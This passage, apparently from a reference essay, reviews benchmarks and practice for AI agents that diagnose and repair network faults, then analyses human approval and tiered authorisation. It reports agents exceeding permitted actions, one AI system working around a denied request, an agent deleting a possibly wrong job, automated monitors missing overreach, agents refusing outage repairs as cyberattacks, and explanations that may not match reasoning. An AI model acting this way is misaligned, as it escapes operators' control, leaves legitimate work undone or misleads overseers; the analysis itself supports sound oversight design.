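| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% |
| HermesAgent, Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% |
| HermesAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% |

Five experts shared the tasks and spent 40 to 60 minutes on each, so the agents are being compared with careful specialists, not tired engineers on a night shift. Three of the four agents did better on CTBench's other 108 tasks, which involve identifying the route that traffic takes through the network. On these, GPT-5.5 got 88.0% right and the experts 96.3%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 32.4%, slightly below its diagnosis score.

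The agents were generally better at identifying the type of fault than its location. GPT-5.5 scored 74.7% for type and 64.0% for location on a measure that gives partial credit. A diagnosis with the right type but the wrong location may be good enough for an engineer who is about to investigate anyway, but software that acts on it could apply the right repair to the wrong router and cause a new fault.

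Diagnosis was also harder with mixed equipment. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the tasks with fewer manufacturers and device types, but 39.1% of those with more. Other differences between the two sets of tasks may explain part of the gap. Most large operators have mixed networks, however, so their results may well be closer to the lower figure.

Agents sometimes reached a correct diagnosis without a complete investigation. GPT-5.5 gave 60 fully correct diagnoses, but in 47 of them it had skipped at least one check that the experts considered necessary. Yan and colleagues accept only one set of commands for each task, so an agent that took another sound route would also lose credit. The finding is still a problem for an operator that wants evidence before it allows a repair. The explanation an agent gives afterwards also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

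In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on an earlier benchmark, NIKA, which covers 54 kinds of network fault. Larger models were better at noticing that something was wrong but still had trouble finding where and why. A stronger model alone may not remove these difficulties. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports on five models run on all of OpenRCA and sorts their failures into twelve types. The most common types persisted in the more capable models, and better instructions alone didn't eliminate them.

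Scores like these go out of date quickly. Clark and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a paper from May, and Yan and colleagues were using Sonnet 5.5 by August. An operator considering an agent would need to test the current model on its own equipment.

### Making the repair

Agents that diagnose a fault correctly do not always correct it. In SREGym, agents corrected 68% to 89% of the faults they had diagnosed correctly, depending on the agent and whether there were distractions. Fu and colleagues cite a worse result for R2Act, another benchmark from 2026, where 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

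The agents in SREGym also corrected 22% to 62% of the faults they had diagnosed wrongly. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. At other times they saw that the fault was still there and tried something else. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no distractions, Stratus averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

Those extra attempts only take up time in a test system, but on a live network each one changes equipment that customers depend on, and some changes can't be reversed. SREGym's repair score measures whether the system was healthy at the end, so an agent that succeeds on its third attempt gets the same credit as one that succeeds on its first. An operator would also want to know how many attempts failed and how each affected the service.

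*Incident-Arena*, from October 2026, has stricter rules. Fu and colleagues built 20 tasks around three applications, two of them real business software, and gave the agent an hour and limited permissions. After the agent stopped, they kept sending traffic for three minutes and measured errors and delays. They also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held. An agent failed if it damaged protected data or changed anything outside its permitted scope, even if the service was working. Grading was automatic and used no language model.

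Under these rules, the best of ten agent configurations, which used models from five developers, succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts. The failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that made something else unsafe. With only 20 tasks, a different choice of faults could shift the result by several percentage points. A few runs also failed because the model repeatedly refused the task as a possible cyberattack. Fu and colleagues allowed three retries before counting a refusal as a failure. An operator might reasonably do the same, because a refusal during an outage leaves the fault unrepaired.

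People may still be much better than automated systems at repairs that must be both safe and effective. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test with 106 faults in PostgreSQL databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. This gap is far larger than the one in CTBench, though the two benchmarks cover different work. Direct evidence on telecom repairs is scarce. CTBench doesn't test them because it uses recordings of equipment, which can't respond to a change. OperAID, which Fu and colleagues also list, checks fixes on a live 5G core but has only three tasks.

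All of these tests give the agent one incident at a time, even if the incident has more than one cause. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts agents in charge of a running system for 90 minutes and introduces about sixty faults during the first hour, with around six active at once on average. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. It receives a growing list of alerts every two minutes and has to decide which ones belong together, what caused them and what to do.

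An agent is scored on three steps for each fault, each worth a third of the credit and taken in order: connecting the fault to the right alerts, locating the cause and completing the repair. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, but Tian and colleagues found that agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. The score is not the percentage of faults fixed, because an agent could reach 50 without repairing anything, by connecting every fault to the right alerts and locating half of the causes.

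The test conditions were harsh, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the test system removed it, and the agent could work for at most 110 seconds at a time. Tian and colleagues chose this pace to put the agents under stress, and don't claim that it resembles a normal hour. They didn't test human engineers, who might also have made few repairs under these conditions. But overlapping faults are common in the outages that matter most, such as AWS's in October 2025, so an agent's score on isolated faults is a poor guide to how it would perform in such an outage.

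Bilal and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey of the wider literature. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run the whole loop. This better supports having an agent investigate while a person or conventional software controls the repair than letting the agent both investigate and repair.

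### Malik's account of a production system

Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking division, is one of the few authors to claim good results from agents repairing a live network. He describes a system at "a major cloud provider" with millions of customers. One agent classifies an incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. Before each action, the system estimates the blast radius, which is the most harm the action could do if it were wrong, and passes the decision to a person if the estimate is too high.

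Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds without human intervention, in minutes instead of hours. It takes unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. He also reports no critical incidents and no actions that exceeded their predicted blast radius.

The text gives no count of incidents or actions, so the zero is hard to interpret. If a system has taken n independent actions and none has caused a critical incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is one in a hundred after 300 actions and one in ten thousand after 30,000. An operator that expects to run thousands of repairs a month could accept the lower rate for some actions, but hardly the higher one.

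Even a large total could mislead if most of the actions were as harmless as port restarts, so readers would need the number of attempts, failures and rollbacks for each type of action. Malik says only that rollbacks occurred in "a small percentage" of attempts. The calculation also assumes that actions fail independently, but the Google Cloud and Optus outages happened because many devices or programs did the same thing at once.

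The count of zero critical incidents also depends on how a critical incident is defined. Malik says the count is zero because the safety framework kept potentially harmful actions from reaching production without appropriate verification, but an action can pass verification and still cause harm. It would help to know how many actions the framework blocked, who looked for harm it had missed, and for how long. The claim about blast radius has a similar weakness, because the actual radius will seldom exceed the prediction if the system predicts a very large one. Readers would need to compare the predicted and actual sizes.

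The 90% figure depends on which incidents the system is allowed to handle. Malik's system gains authority in categories where it has performed well and loses it where it fails. This is a sensible way to limit risk, but it also removes the difficult categories from the success rate. If the supported categories made up 30% of all incidents, a 90% success rate within them would mean the system resolved only 27% of all incidents. Malik acknowledges that the system covers only some types of incident but doesn't give their actual share in the text.

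Malik's system works from written procedures that it derives from engineers' earlier repairs, and it sends unfamiliar incidents to people. So even if every claim is accurate, the evidence only concerns faults that someone has already solved. Facebook's rule-based program was already repairing known faults at a high rate in 2018. Malik's system, for good reason, makes little unsupervised use of the flexibility that distinguishes an agent from a script.

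### Actions outside the agent's authority

An agent can also take unauthorised actions, even when its diagnosis is right. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ji and colleagues (2026), who gave programming agents incomplete instructions for operations work. The agents went beyond the permitted actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Operators often write incomplete instructions, especially during an outage. An engineer told to "get the service working again" will usually know not to delete a customer's data, even though the instruction doesn't say so.

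Such behaviour has also occurred outside experiments. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) refers to an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request had been denied. The portal wasn't a telecom network and the system wasn't repairing a fault, so the case doesn't show how often a repair agent would do the same. It is still relevant to how well a refusal protects an operator when the agent can work around it.

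Working around a refusal is often part of an agent's job. In some CTBench tasks, the most direct diagnostic command isn't available, and a good agent has to reach the answer through other commands. GPT-5.5 solved 14 of 19 such tasks when the researchers restored the direct command and only 7 when they didn't, so developers have good reason to make agents more persistent. But it can be hard for an agent to tell whether a command failed because the device doesn't support it or because the agent lacks permission. An agent that persists when a command is unsupported could therefore also violate its permissions more often, unless something outside the agent enforces them.

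AI-written code can also cause outages, even when no agent is running the network. Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its controls on code after outages, including one caused by AI. An operator that restricts its repair agent's actions would still need to review AI-written changes that arrive through the ordinary release process.

An agent that stays within its permissions can still take a harmful action if someone has falsified the telemetry (measurements and logs) it relies on, a threat that Bilal and colleagues include in their survey. Honest mistakes can also mislead it. A customer may report that the internet is down when only one website has failed, or name the wrong building. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 200 network scenarios that begin with unreliable reports of this kind. The paper presents such reports as a problem to solve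 before agents can be of much value in production.

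## Does human approval make a corrective action safer?

Operators can respond to these weaknesses by requiring an engineer to approve each repair before it runs. Deutsche Telekom plans to keep human approval for critical changes, and Malik's system passes its riskiest decisions to people. Whether this makes repairs safer depends on how well the engineer can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and on what happens to the network while the repair awaits approval.

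### What an engineer may know

Engineers often know things that no counter or log records. Suppose the line card software proposes moving its 40 gigabits of traffic to the second route. The route is healthy and has room, so the proposal passes every check. But a contractor may be about to cut the power at a site along that route, or emergency services may need its spare capacity after a train crash. An engineer who knows this can refuse the move. Similarly, staff at a payment system may know that a bank is halfway through resending a batch of payments, and that a failover now would make it hard to tell which payments had gone through.

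A person approving an AI agent's action may also know what the instruction meant. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by Anthropic about its programming agent, describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched for jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. The user would have known whether it was the right job.

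This advantage depends on asking the right person. An engineer who came on shift ten minutes ago may not have heard about the contractor. Operators can also connect the software to the maintenance calendar, which removes the engineer's advantage on planned work. Human approval helps most when the relevant fact is too recent or too unusual for anyone to have entered it into a system.

The review also has to happen. Before AT&T's 2024 outage, nobody carried out the one that the company's procedures required.

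### The cost of waiting

The faulty line card loses 2% of its 40 gigabits a second of traffic. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to wake up, log in, read the evidence and answer, the card loses about 90 gigabytes in that time. Customers' video stutters while they wait, but the delay doesn't make the fault any harder to correct.

Other faults spread too quickly to wait for human approval. In AT&T's outage, every phone lost its connection three minutes after the employee's mistake. Losses in financial markets can also grow within minutes, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

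Alerting a person usually takes less time than finding and fixing the problem. In Google's 2019 outage, the alert took two minutes, but finding the cause and halting the maintenance software took more than an hour.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, explains part of this delay. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once, without that preparation, has very little information to go on. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. When the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut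 it down.

Even ordinary approval delays are long compared with the downtime limits some operators promise. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) examines 103 reports that Google's staff wrote after major network failures over two years. Google aimed for at most a few minutes of downtime a month for its most important traffic, but about 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. If that traffic were down throughout a 15-minute wait for approval, the wait alone would exceed the monthly limit.

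Waiting for approval also means that the software acts on older evidence. AWS's slow Enactor overwrote a newer plan with an old one because its check was out of date, and human approval can lengthen the same gap between check and action. If the software prepares a proposal at 3:00 and an engineer approves it at 3:15, the action relies on a capacity calculation from 3:00. Govindan and colleagues found that some failures happened because the network had changed since engineers assessed an operation's risk, and they recommend reassessing the risk at every step. Repair software should therefore repeat its checks after approval and cancel the action if the results have changed.

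### Practice and attention

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation removes the practice people need to take over from it. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Once software handles the routine work, they rarely control the plant or use what they know about it. But designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, so operators need more skill than before to handle the remaining faults.

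If an engineer used to repair 20 faults a week and an agent now repairs 19 of them, the engineer repairs only one, probably the hardest. The first people to supervise the agent may still do well because they remember repairing faults by hand. Bainbridge feared that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to intervene.

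Approving a proposal takes less manual skill than making the repair, but the judgement may be just as hard. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can weigh more factors, faster, than the person who is supposed to check it. The person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

Agents don't yet have that advantage in diagnosis. The human experts in CTBench did much better than the best agent, so a careful engineer could catch many of an agent's mistakes. But the experts spent most of an hour on each fault, and an engineer who spends two minutes on a proposal is unlikely to match their accuracy.

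People also pay less attention when a system usually works. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental studies of complacency and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. These conditions are similar to those in a control room during an outage.

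A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the evidence less. An engineer may overlook rising packet loss because the agent raised no alert (an error of omission), or approve restarting one router when the counters on the screen point to another (an error of commission). Experts make both kinds of error, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

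### What approval rates show

Claude Code can ask the user for approval before it runs commands that could change something. It did so by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began switching many users to an automated check. Anthropic's engineering article reports that users accept 93% of these requests, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%.

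We can't judge from the approval rate alone whether users are careful. If nearly all requests are safe, careful users will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and users refuse 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 refusals include all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

To measure how carefully people review permission requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

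Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The table shows the overlap between the two checks, calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

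Adding the human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because some bad actions look harmless to both people and software. An operator therefore can't multiply the error rates of two checks as if they failed independently.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had already handled 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

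These results come from a company that was promoting the feature it tested. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and the commands were obviously dangerous. The study is therefore weak evidence about engineers who review two changes a week to a core network they know well. It also doesn't test whether people would refuse a valid but unwise action because of something they know, which is the best reason to ask for their approval. The experiment does show that people can miss an obvious danger when it arrives among many routine requests.

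Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

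Its engineering article gives a reason why that may help. In a test on 52 real cases of the agent overreaching, auto mode let 17% of the actions through. In most of the misses that staff examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user can judge much better whether they agreed.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If an operator asks its engineers to approve every port restart, one of them might write a script to approve the requests automatically.

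### The human record at Google

An agent's mistakes are easier to judge when compared with the mistakes people make without one. Of the 103 failures that Govindan and colleagues studied, nearly 70 occurred while the affected equipment was undergoing a management operation, such as a router upgrade or a software release. Engineers planned and ran these operations, often using scripts.

We can't calculate the failure rate of human changes from this figure, because the reports cover only new kinds of failure and omit the number of successful operations. Some failures also happened during an operation that didn't cause them. But people had assessed the risk of these operations beforehand, and some of their assessments were badly wrong.

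In one case, engineers planned to switch off 30% of the switches in a data centre network at a time while they worked on the power supply. They expected to lose about 30% of the network's capacity and judged the work safe, but the network lost more than 50% because of how the switches and the power supply were arranged. A second engineer reviewing the plan would have seen the same estimate and probably approved it. Google later replaced such estimates with an automated tool.

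People can also misunderstand the action they are approving. Google has several ways to "drain" a link, or take traffic off it. In another failure, operators who were about to test a link chose the option that only makes it less preferred. The link kept carrying some traffic, the tests destroyed part of that traffic, and the control software for the whole data centre network eventually failed. An approval request worded "drain link" would not have shown which option the operators had chosen.

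Google's engineers sometimes investigated the wrong anomaly first, as the agents in SREGym did. The engineers could also stop paying attention when monitoring systems raised too many alarms. Govindan and colleagues report that partly automating management operations improved availability overall, although the automation also caused some large failures.

### Approval as false reassurance

An approval step that doesn't work can be worse than none if it leads an operator to use a system it would otherwise reject. Green (2022) makes this argument about the public sector in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most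 of the evidence suggests that people can't.

Giving people the power to overrule an algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because they often overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some experiments they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

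Green argues that rules requiring human oversight make a flawed system look safe enough to use and shift the blame from the leaders who chose it to the front-line worker who approved its decision. He thinks that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must frequently overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. By this reasoning, if a telecom operator's agent often identifies the wrong router as faulty, the operator should improve the agent's diagnosis, because requiring human approval doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

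The comparison with networks has limits, because a judge may wait years to learn whether a decision to release someone was right, whereas an engineer can see within a minute whether packet loss has stopped. Engineers therefore have a better chance of learning when to trust the software. They learn less from refusing an action, because they seldom find out what it would have done. Green also cites a US child welfare system in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so human oversight doesn't always fail.

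Green does not want agencies to let algorithms decide alone either. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would be able to review and approve the case before the system goes into use. A network operator could adopt at least the evidence requirement by testing its reviewers before counting their approval as a safeguard.

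### Designing the approval screen

Many approval screens encourage agreement by showing a recommendation, a paragraph in its favour and a button. A better screen could show the counters, recent changes and planned maintenance, and ask the engineer for a likely cause, before revealing the software's proposal. If the proposal doesn't fit that cause, the engineer has a reason to investigate.

Anthropic made a similar choice for auto mode. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision. When the developers added those explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the model got worse at catching overreaching actions. An engineer needs the measurements, but may also judge a proposal better without reading the agent's explanation for it.

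An independent diagnosis takes time, though. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Operators would have to reserve independent diagnosis for a small number of important actions.

The screen should also state the blast radius, such as the number of devices affected. Google operators once meant to take two devices out of service but removed hundreds because of an error in a wildcard, a pattern that selects devices by name. An engineer might approve such a pattern at a glance, but would probably stop if the screen showed "312 devices". Google now requires two lists from separate sources for such changes, one naming every device to remove and the other every device to leave running. The software rejects the change if the lists conflict.

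Reviewers need enough time to read all this, and the operator must decide what the software does if nobody answers. The Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Asking them to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. An engineer could likewise approve a whole repair, including its rollback, instead of ten separate commands.

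Operators can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong proposals among the real ones, with a safeguard that stops the planted ones from running. Anthropic did essentially this with its testers. The estimated catch rate would be imprecise at first because the sample would be small. If engineers caught 18 of 20 planted proposals, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would be about 68% to 99%.

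Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea of irony to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they were meant to solve. Planted faulty proposals might have that effect if they were frequent, or if managers used them to punish people. An operator could keep them rare, reveal each one right after the decision, and check whether engineers began to refuse good repairs.

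Planted proposals test judgement but don't restore the skill of repairing a network by hand. For that, Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or having them train on a simulator where that isn't practical. A simulator can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general ways of solving problems instead of set responses.

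## Which corrective actions may run without prior approval?

An operator needs an authorisation threshold, a rule for whether an action may run at once, must wait for approval or may not run at all. Engineers who must approve every port restart will soon approve without looking, but letting software disconnect a whole region without approval risks a national outage.

### What the threshold depends on

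Some faults do far more harm per minute than others. This harm can be measured in customer-minutes, where one customer-minute is one customer without service for one minute. If a fault cuts off 2,000 customers, a 15-minute wait for approval adds 30,000 customer-minutes. If the fault is spreading and the number of customers affected doubles every five minutes, the same wait adds about 100,000.

The operator has to weigh this against the action's blast radius, which depends on both the command and the state of the network. Switching off one of four links to a site may affect nobody, but switching off the last one disconnects the site.

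Reversibility affects how long the harm lasts. AT&T's customers stayed offline long after engineers had removed the faulty equipment, so an operator should check that a rollback exists and estimate how long service would take to return after it.

The operator also needs to know how likely the action is to be right. An otherwise correct repair counts as wrong if the software applies it to the wrong router. The best source for this probability is the outcomes of earlier repairs of the same kind.

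However, earlier outcomes are a poor guide to new kinds of fault, on which every agent in the SREGym tests did much worse. An operator that used an overall success rate to set a threshold for unfamiliar faults would make it far too lenient.

Customer-minutes are a poor measure of the harm from blocked emergency calls, because someone may die if a single call fails. An operator might therefore require approval for any action that could block these calls. But it should still allow some automatic action on the equipment that carries them. As the Optus outage showed, a base station that has lost its connection to the core network needs to release phones to other networks without waiting for approval.

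### Weighing the delay against a wrong action

The following rule is this reference's illustration, not an industry standard. If waiting causes L units of harm per minute and approval takes T minutes, waiting for approval causes L × T units of harm.

Let p be the chance that the action is right, q the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and H the harm that a wrong one does. Approval prevents harm only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves (1 − p) × q × H. Acting at once is better when

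L × T > (1 − p) × q × H.

Suppose a fault has cut off 2,000 customers and approval takes 15 minutes. The software is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer catches half its mistakes. The table compares an action that could cut off a large area with one that can affect only a small area briefly.

| | Wide action | Limited action |
|---|---|---|
| Customers a wrong action could cut off | 100,000 | 10,000 |
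| Duration | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Harm if wrong (H) | 6,000,000 customer-minutes | 100,000 customer-minutes |
| Cost of waiting | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Average saving from approval | 150,000 | 2,500 |
| Better choice | Ask | Act |

The wide action could run immediately only if p were above 0.99. No agent in CTBench came close to that, and Facebook's program reached it mostly on small repairs that didn't require such high accuracy.

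Operators usually find it easier to limit an action than to make the software more accurate. With the same p and q, the two sides of the rule are equal when H is 1.2 million customer-minutes, or 20,000 customers cut off for an hour. An operator could keep H below that figure by applying a repair to one district at a time and checking the result before continuing.

The threshold can also change with the time of day. If a staffed control room answers in one minute, waiting for approval loses only 2,000 customer-minutes, so asking first becomes slightly better even for the limited action. At three in the morning, when the engineer is asleep at home, the same action should run at once.

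### What the rule leaves out

When the reviewer is careless, the rule can favour acting without approval even though the action is dangerous. If q is only 0.05, roughly the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session, requiring approval for the wide action saves 15,000 customer-minutes, which is less than the loss the delay causes. But without approval, an average of 300,000 customer-minutes would still be lost to the action's mistakes. Both choices the rule compares are bad here, so the operator should limit the action, find a more careful reviewer or have an engineer make the repair.

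Reviewers also refuse good repairs, which leaves the fault in place until someone tries again. If they refuse 5% of good repairs and each refusal prolongs the fault by an hour, asking for approval adds an average of 5,700 customer-minutes, which changes neither result in the table. If each refusal prolonged the fault by a day, asking would add 136,800 customer-minutes, and acting at once would be slightly better even for the wide action. Refusing a bad repair doesn't prolong the fault, because the repair wouldn't have fixed it.

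The most serious omission is the rare catastrophe. An outage like the one at Optus, which left about 10 million subscribers offline for 12 hours, amounts to 7.2 billion customer-minutes. Suppose a wrong limited action usually does no more harm than the table assumes but occasionally sets off an outage of that size. If more than about one in 6,500 wrong actions did so, it would be better to ask for approval first.

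With p at 0.95, that is one in 130,000 actions, counting both right and wrong ones. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, an operator would need almost 400,000 independent actions without such an outage. Few operators could collect that many for a single type of repair. They would do better to build in limits that stop a wrong action from spreading, so they don't need to estimate such a small probability.

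### Sorting actions into tiers

An operator can do the calculation in advance for each type of action and sort the actions into tiers, since nobody can estimate five quantities during every incident. Some actions already run without approval, such as Facebook's port restarts and the radio adjustments in Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025). The tiers below are also illustrative.

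| Tier | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Restart a crashed process or an unresponsive port | One device, with little or no service left to lose |
| Act within limits | Reallocate radio resources at a festival, move traffic to another route, disable a faulty link | A fresh check of spare capacity, automatic rollback and a person on the loop |
| Ask first | Restart a line card with working ports, switch a core site to its standby, restore old software on many routers | The engineer sees the evidence, the devices affected and the rollback plan |
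| Ask two people | Withdraw the routes for a region, disconnect the core from the radio network | A tested plan for reconnecting customers and a check on emergency calls |
| Never | Delete the log, widen the software's own permissions | None |

Withdrawing a region's routes takes its customers offline by announcing to other networks that its addresses are no longer reachable. This action belongs near the bottom of the table, even if the software is very likely to be right, because H is so large.

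An action's tier should depend on the command, its target and the current state of the network. Restarting a process on one base station might interrupt a few calls, but restarting the process that registers subscribers could disconnect a city. Software that classifies actions only by command name will put both restarts in the top row.

AT&T's protect mode is the hardest case to classify, because a fault can spread within minutes, before two people have answered a request for approval. An operator could let software isolate the one piece of equipment sending bad traffic and require approval for anything wider. If the operator believes that only a national disconnection would protect the core network, it has to approve that response in advance and rehearse the recovery.

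In *Telecoms operators need a governance-first approach to AgenticOps*, Kalia, who works for the operator Omantel, proposes a simpler version of such tiers. Agents would only advise on high-risk changes to the core and would have full autonomy only for low-risk, reversible functions such as load balancing. The principle is sound, but autonomy for load balancing needs a condition. The failovers that prolonged the AWS outage were part of load balancing, and each was reversible and probably harmless by itself.

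### A draft scheme for AI agents on routers

Smith and Pai (2026) set out much more detailed rules in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft has no official standing. The IETF lists it as an individual submission with no working group or consensus behind it, and both expiry dates printed in it, in August and September 2026, have passed.

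In this scheme, the language model can only propose an action. Separate software, often called a policy engine, checks the proposal and carries it out if it passes. The developer writes a fixed catalogue of possible actions, and the operator chooses which of them may run. The policy engine discards proposals for any other action. Each action in the catalogue has a risk level.

| Risk level | Effect | Examples | Default treatment |
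|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing lasting | Clear a counter, request routes again from a neighbour | Runs without approval |
| Medium | Temporary disruption | Reset a routing session, switch a port off and on | Runs without approval |
| High | Significant disruption or a permanent change | Change a routing metric or a neighbour's configuration | Waits for approval |

These defaults apply only after the operator has turned on automatic repair and turned off a trial mode that makes no real changes. Operators cannot allow certain actions, including deleting a section of the configuration, changing routing policy, altering login controls and running arbitrary commands.

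The levels fit the line card example badly. Moving the card's traffic means changing a routing metric, so the software would have to wake an engineer to approve it, even though the second route has room and one command would undo the change. Yet the software could switch the port off and on without approval, although the port carries 40 gigabits a second. Smith and Pai base the levels on the kind of disruption an action causes, not on how many customers it affects, so an operator that adopted the scheme would have to set its own customer threshold for changing the level.

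They also bar the agent from repairs whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as moving traffic off a port, changing the port and moving the traffic back. They argue that an agent can't reliably predict how the steps will interact, or reliably handle a sequence that fails halfway. But Facebook found that botched repairs did less harm when technicians moved traffic away first. An operator could keep that benefit by letting the agent start a tested script that performs the whole sequence and runs its own checks between steps.

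When the agent is uncertain, Smith and Pai require it to do nothing and alert a person, because they think a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. In the worked example, that holds for the wide action but not the limited one. A better default for uncertain cases would depend on how much harm the action could do.

The agent must also stop making repairs when two or more critical routing problems appear in the same round of measurements. The network may then be finding new routes by itself, and another change could disrupt that process. This precaution would suit an outage like the one at AWS, in which automatic corrections kept triggering one another. But it also stops the agent during the largest incidents, when delays do the most harm, so the operator needs engineers who can take over quickly.

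Smith and Pai's treatment of irreversible actions is less convincing. They allow these actions without approval only when the fault is critical, and less often than other actions. Waiting is more harmful when a fault is critical, but that doesn't reduce the harm if the diagnosis is wrong. An irreversible action with a large blast radius should need approval however serious the fault is.

The scheme does not cover conventional automation, even though fixed rules were involved in the Google Cloud, AT&T, Optus and AWS outages. An operator that considers an action too dangerous for an agent has no good reason to let an equally accurate script take it.

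### A contract for each level of authority

In their survey, Bilal and colleagues instead describe a ladder of authority. Each rung specifies the tools an agent may use to read data, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. On the lowest rung, the agent only retrieves and summarises information. On higher rungs, it investigates faults, then proposes changes or makes limited ones, and at the top it runs the whole closed loop. They treat drafting a change and applying it as separate permissions, so an agent can write a new configuration without being able to install it.

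Each rung has a template, called an operational assurance contract, that lists what must be in place before an agent gets that rung's authority. The table shows the contract filled in for the line card, with invented entries.

| Part of the contract | Entry for moving traffic off the card |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read counters on both routes, change the metric of the faulty link |
| Required evidence | Packet loss on one card, normal optical signal, short queues |
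| Independent check | Other software confirms that the second route will stay below 90 gigabits a second |
| Budget | One change, completed within two minutes |
| Rollout and rollback | Change one link, and restore the old metric if the second route drops packets |
| Record | The readings, the check, the change and the result |

Unlike a risk level alone, the contract ties permission to evidence. If the optical reading is missing, the agent may not move the traffic, however harmless the action usually is. Bilal and colleagues also grade the evidence: signed configuration records are authoritative, old procedures and tickets are advisory, and chat messages or log entries that users can influence are untrusted. An agent may use an untrusted message to form a theory about the fault, but needs an independent check before it changes anything. For example, if a customer reports that a building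 is offline, the agent should confirm this from the network before it restarts any equipment there.

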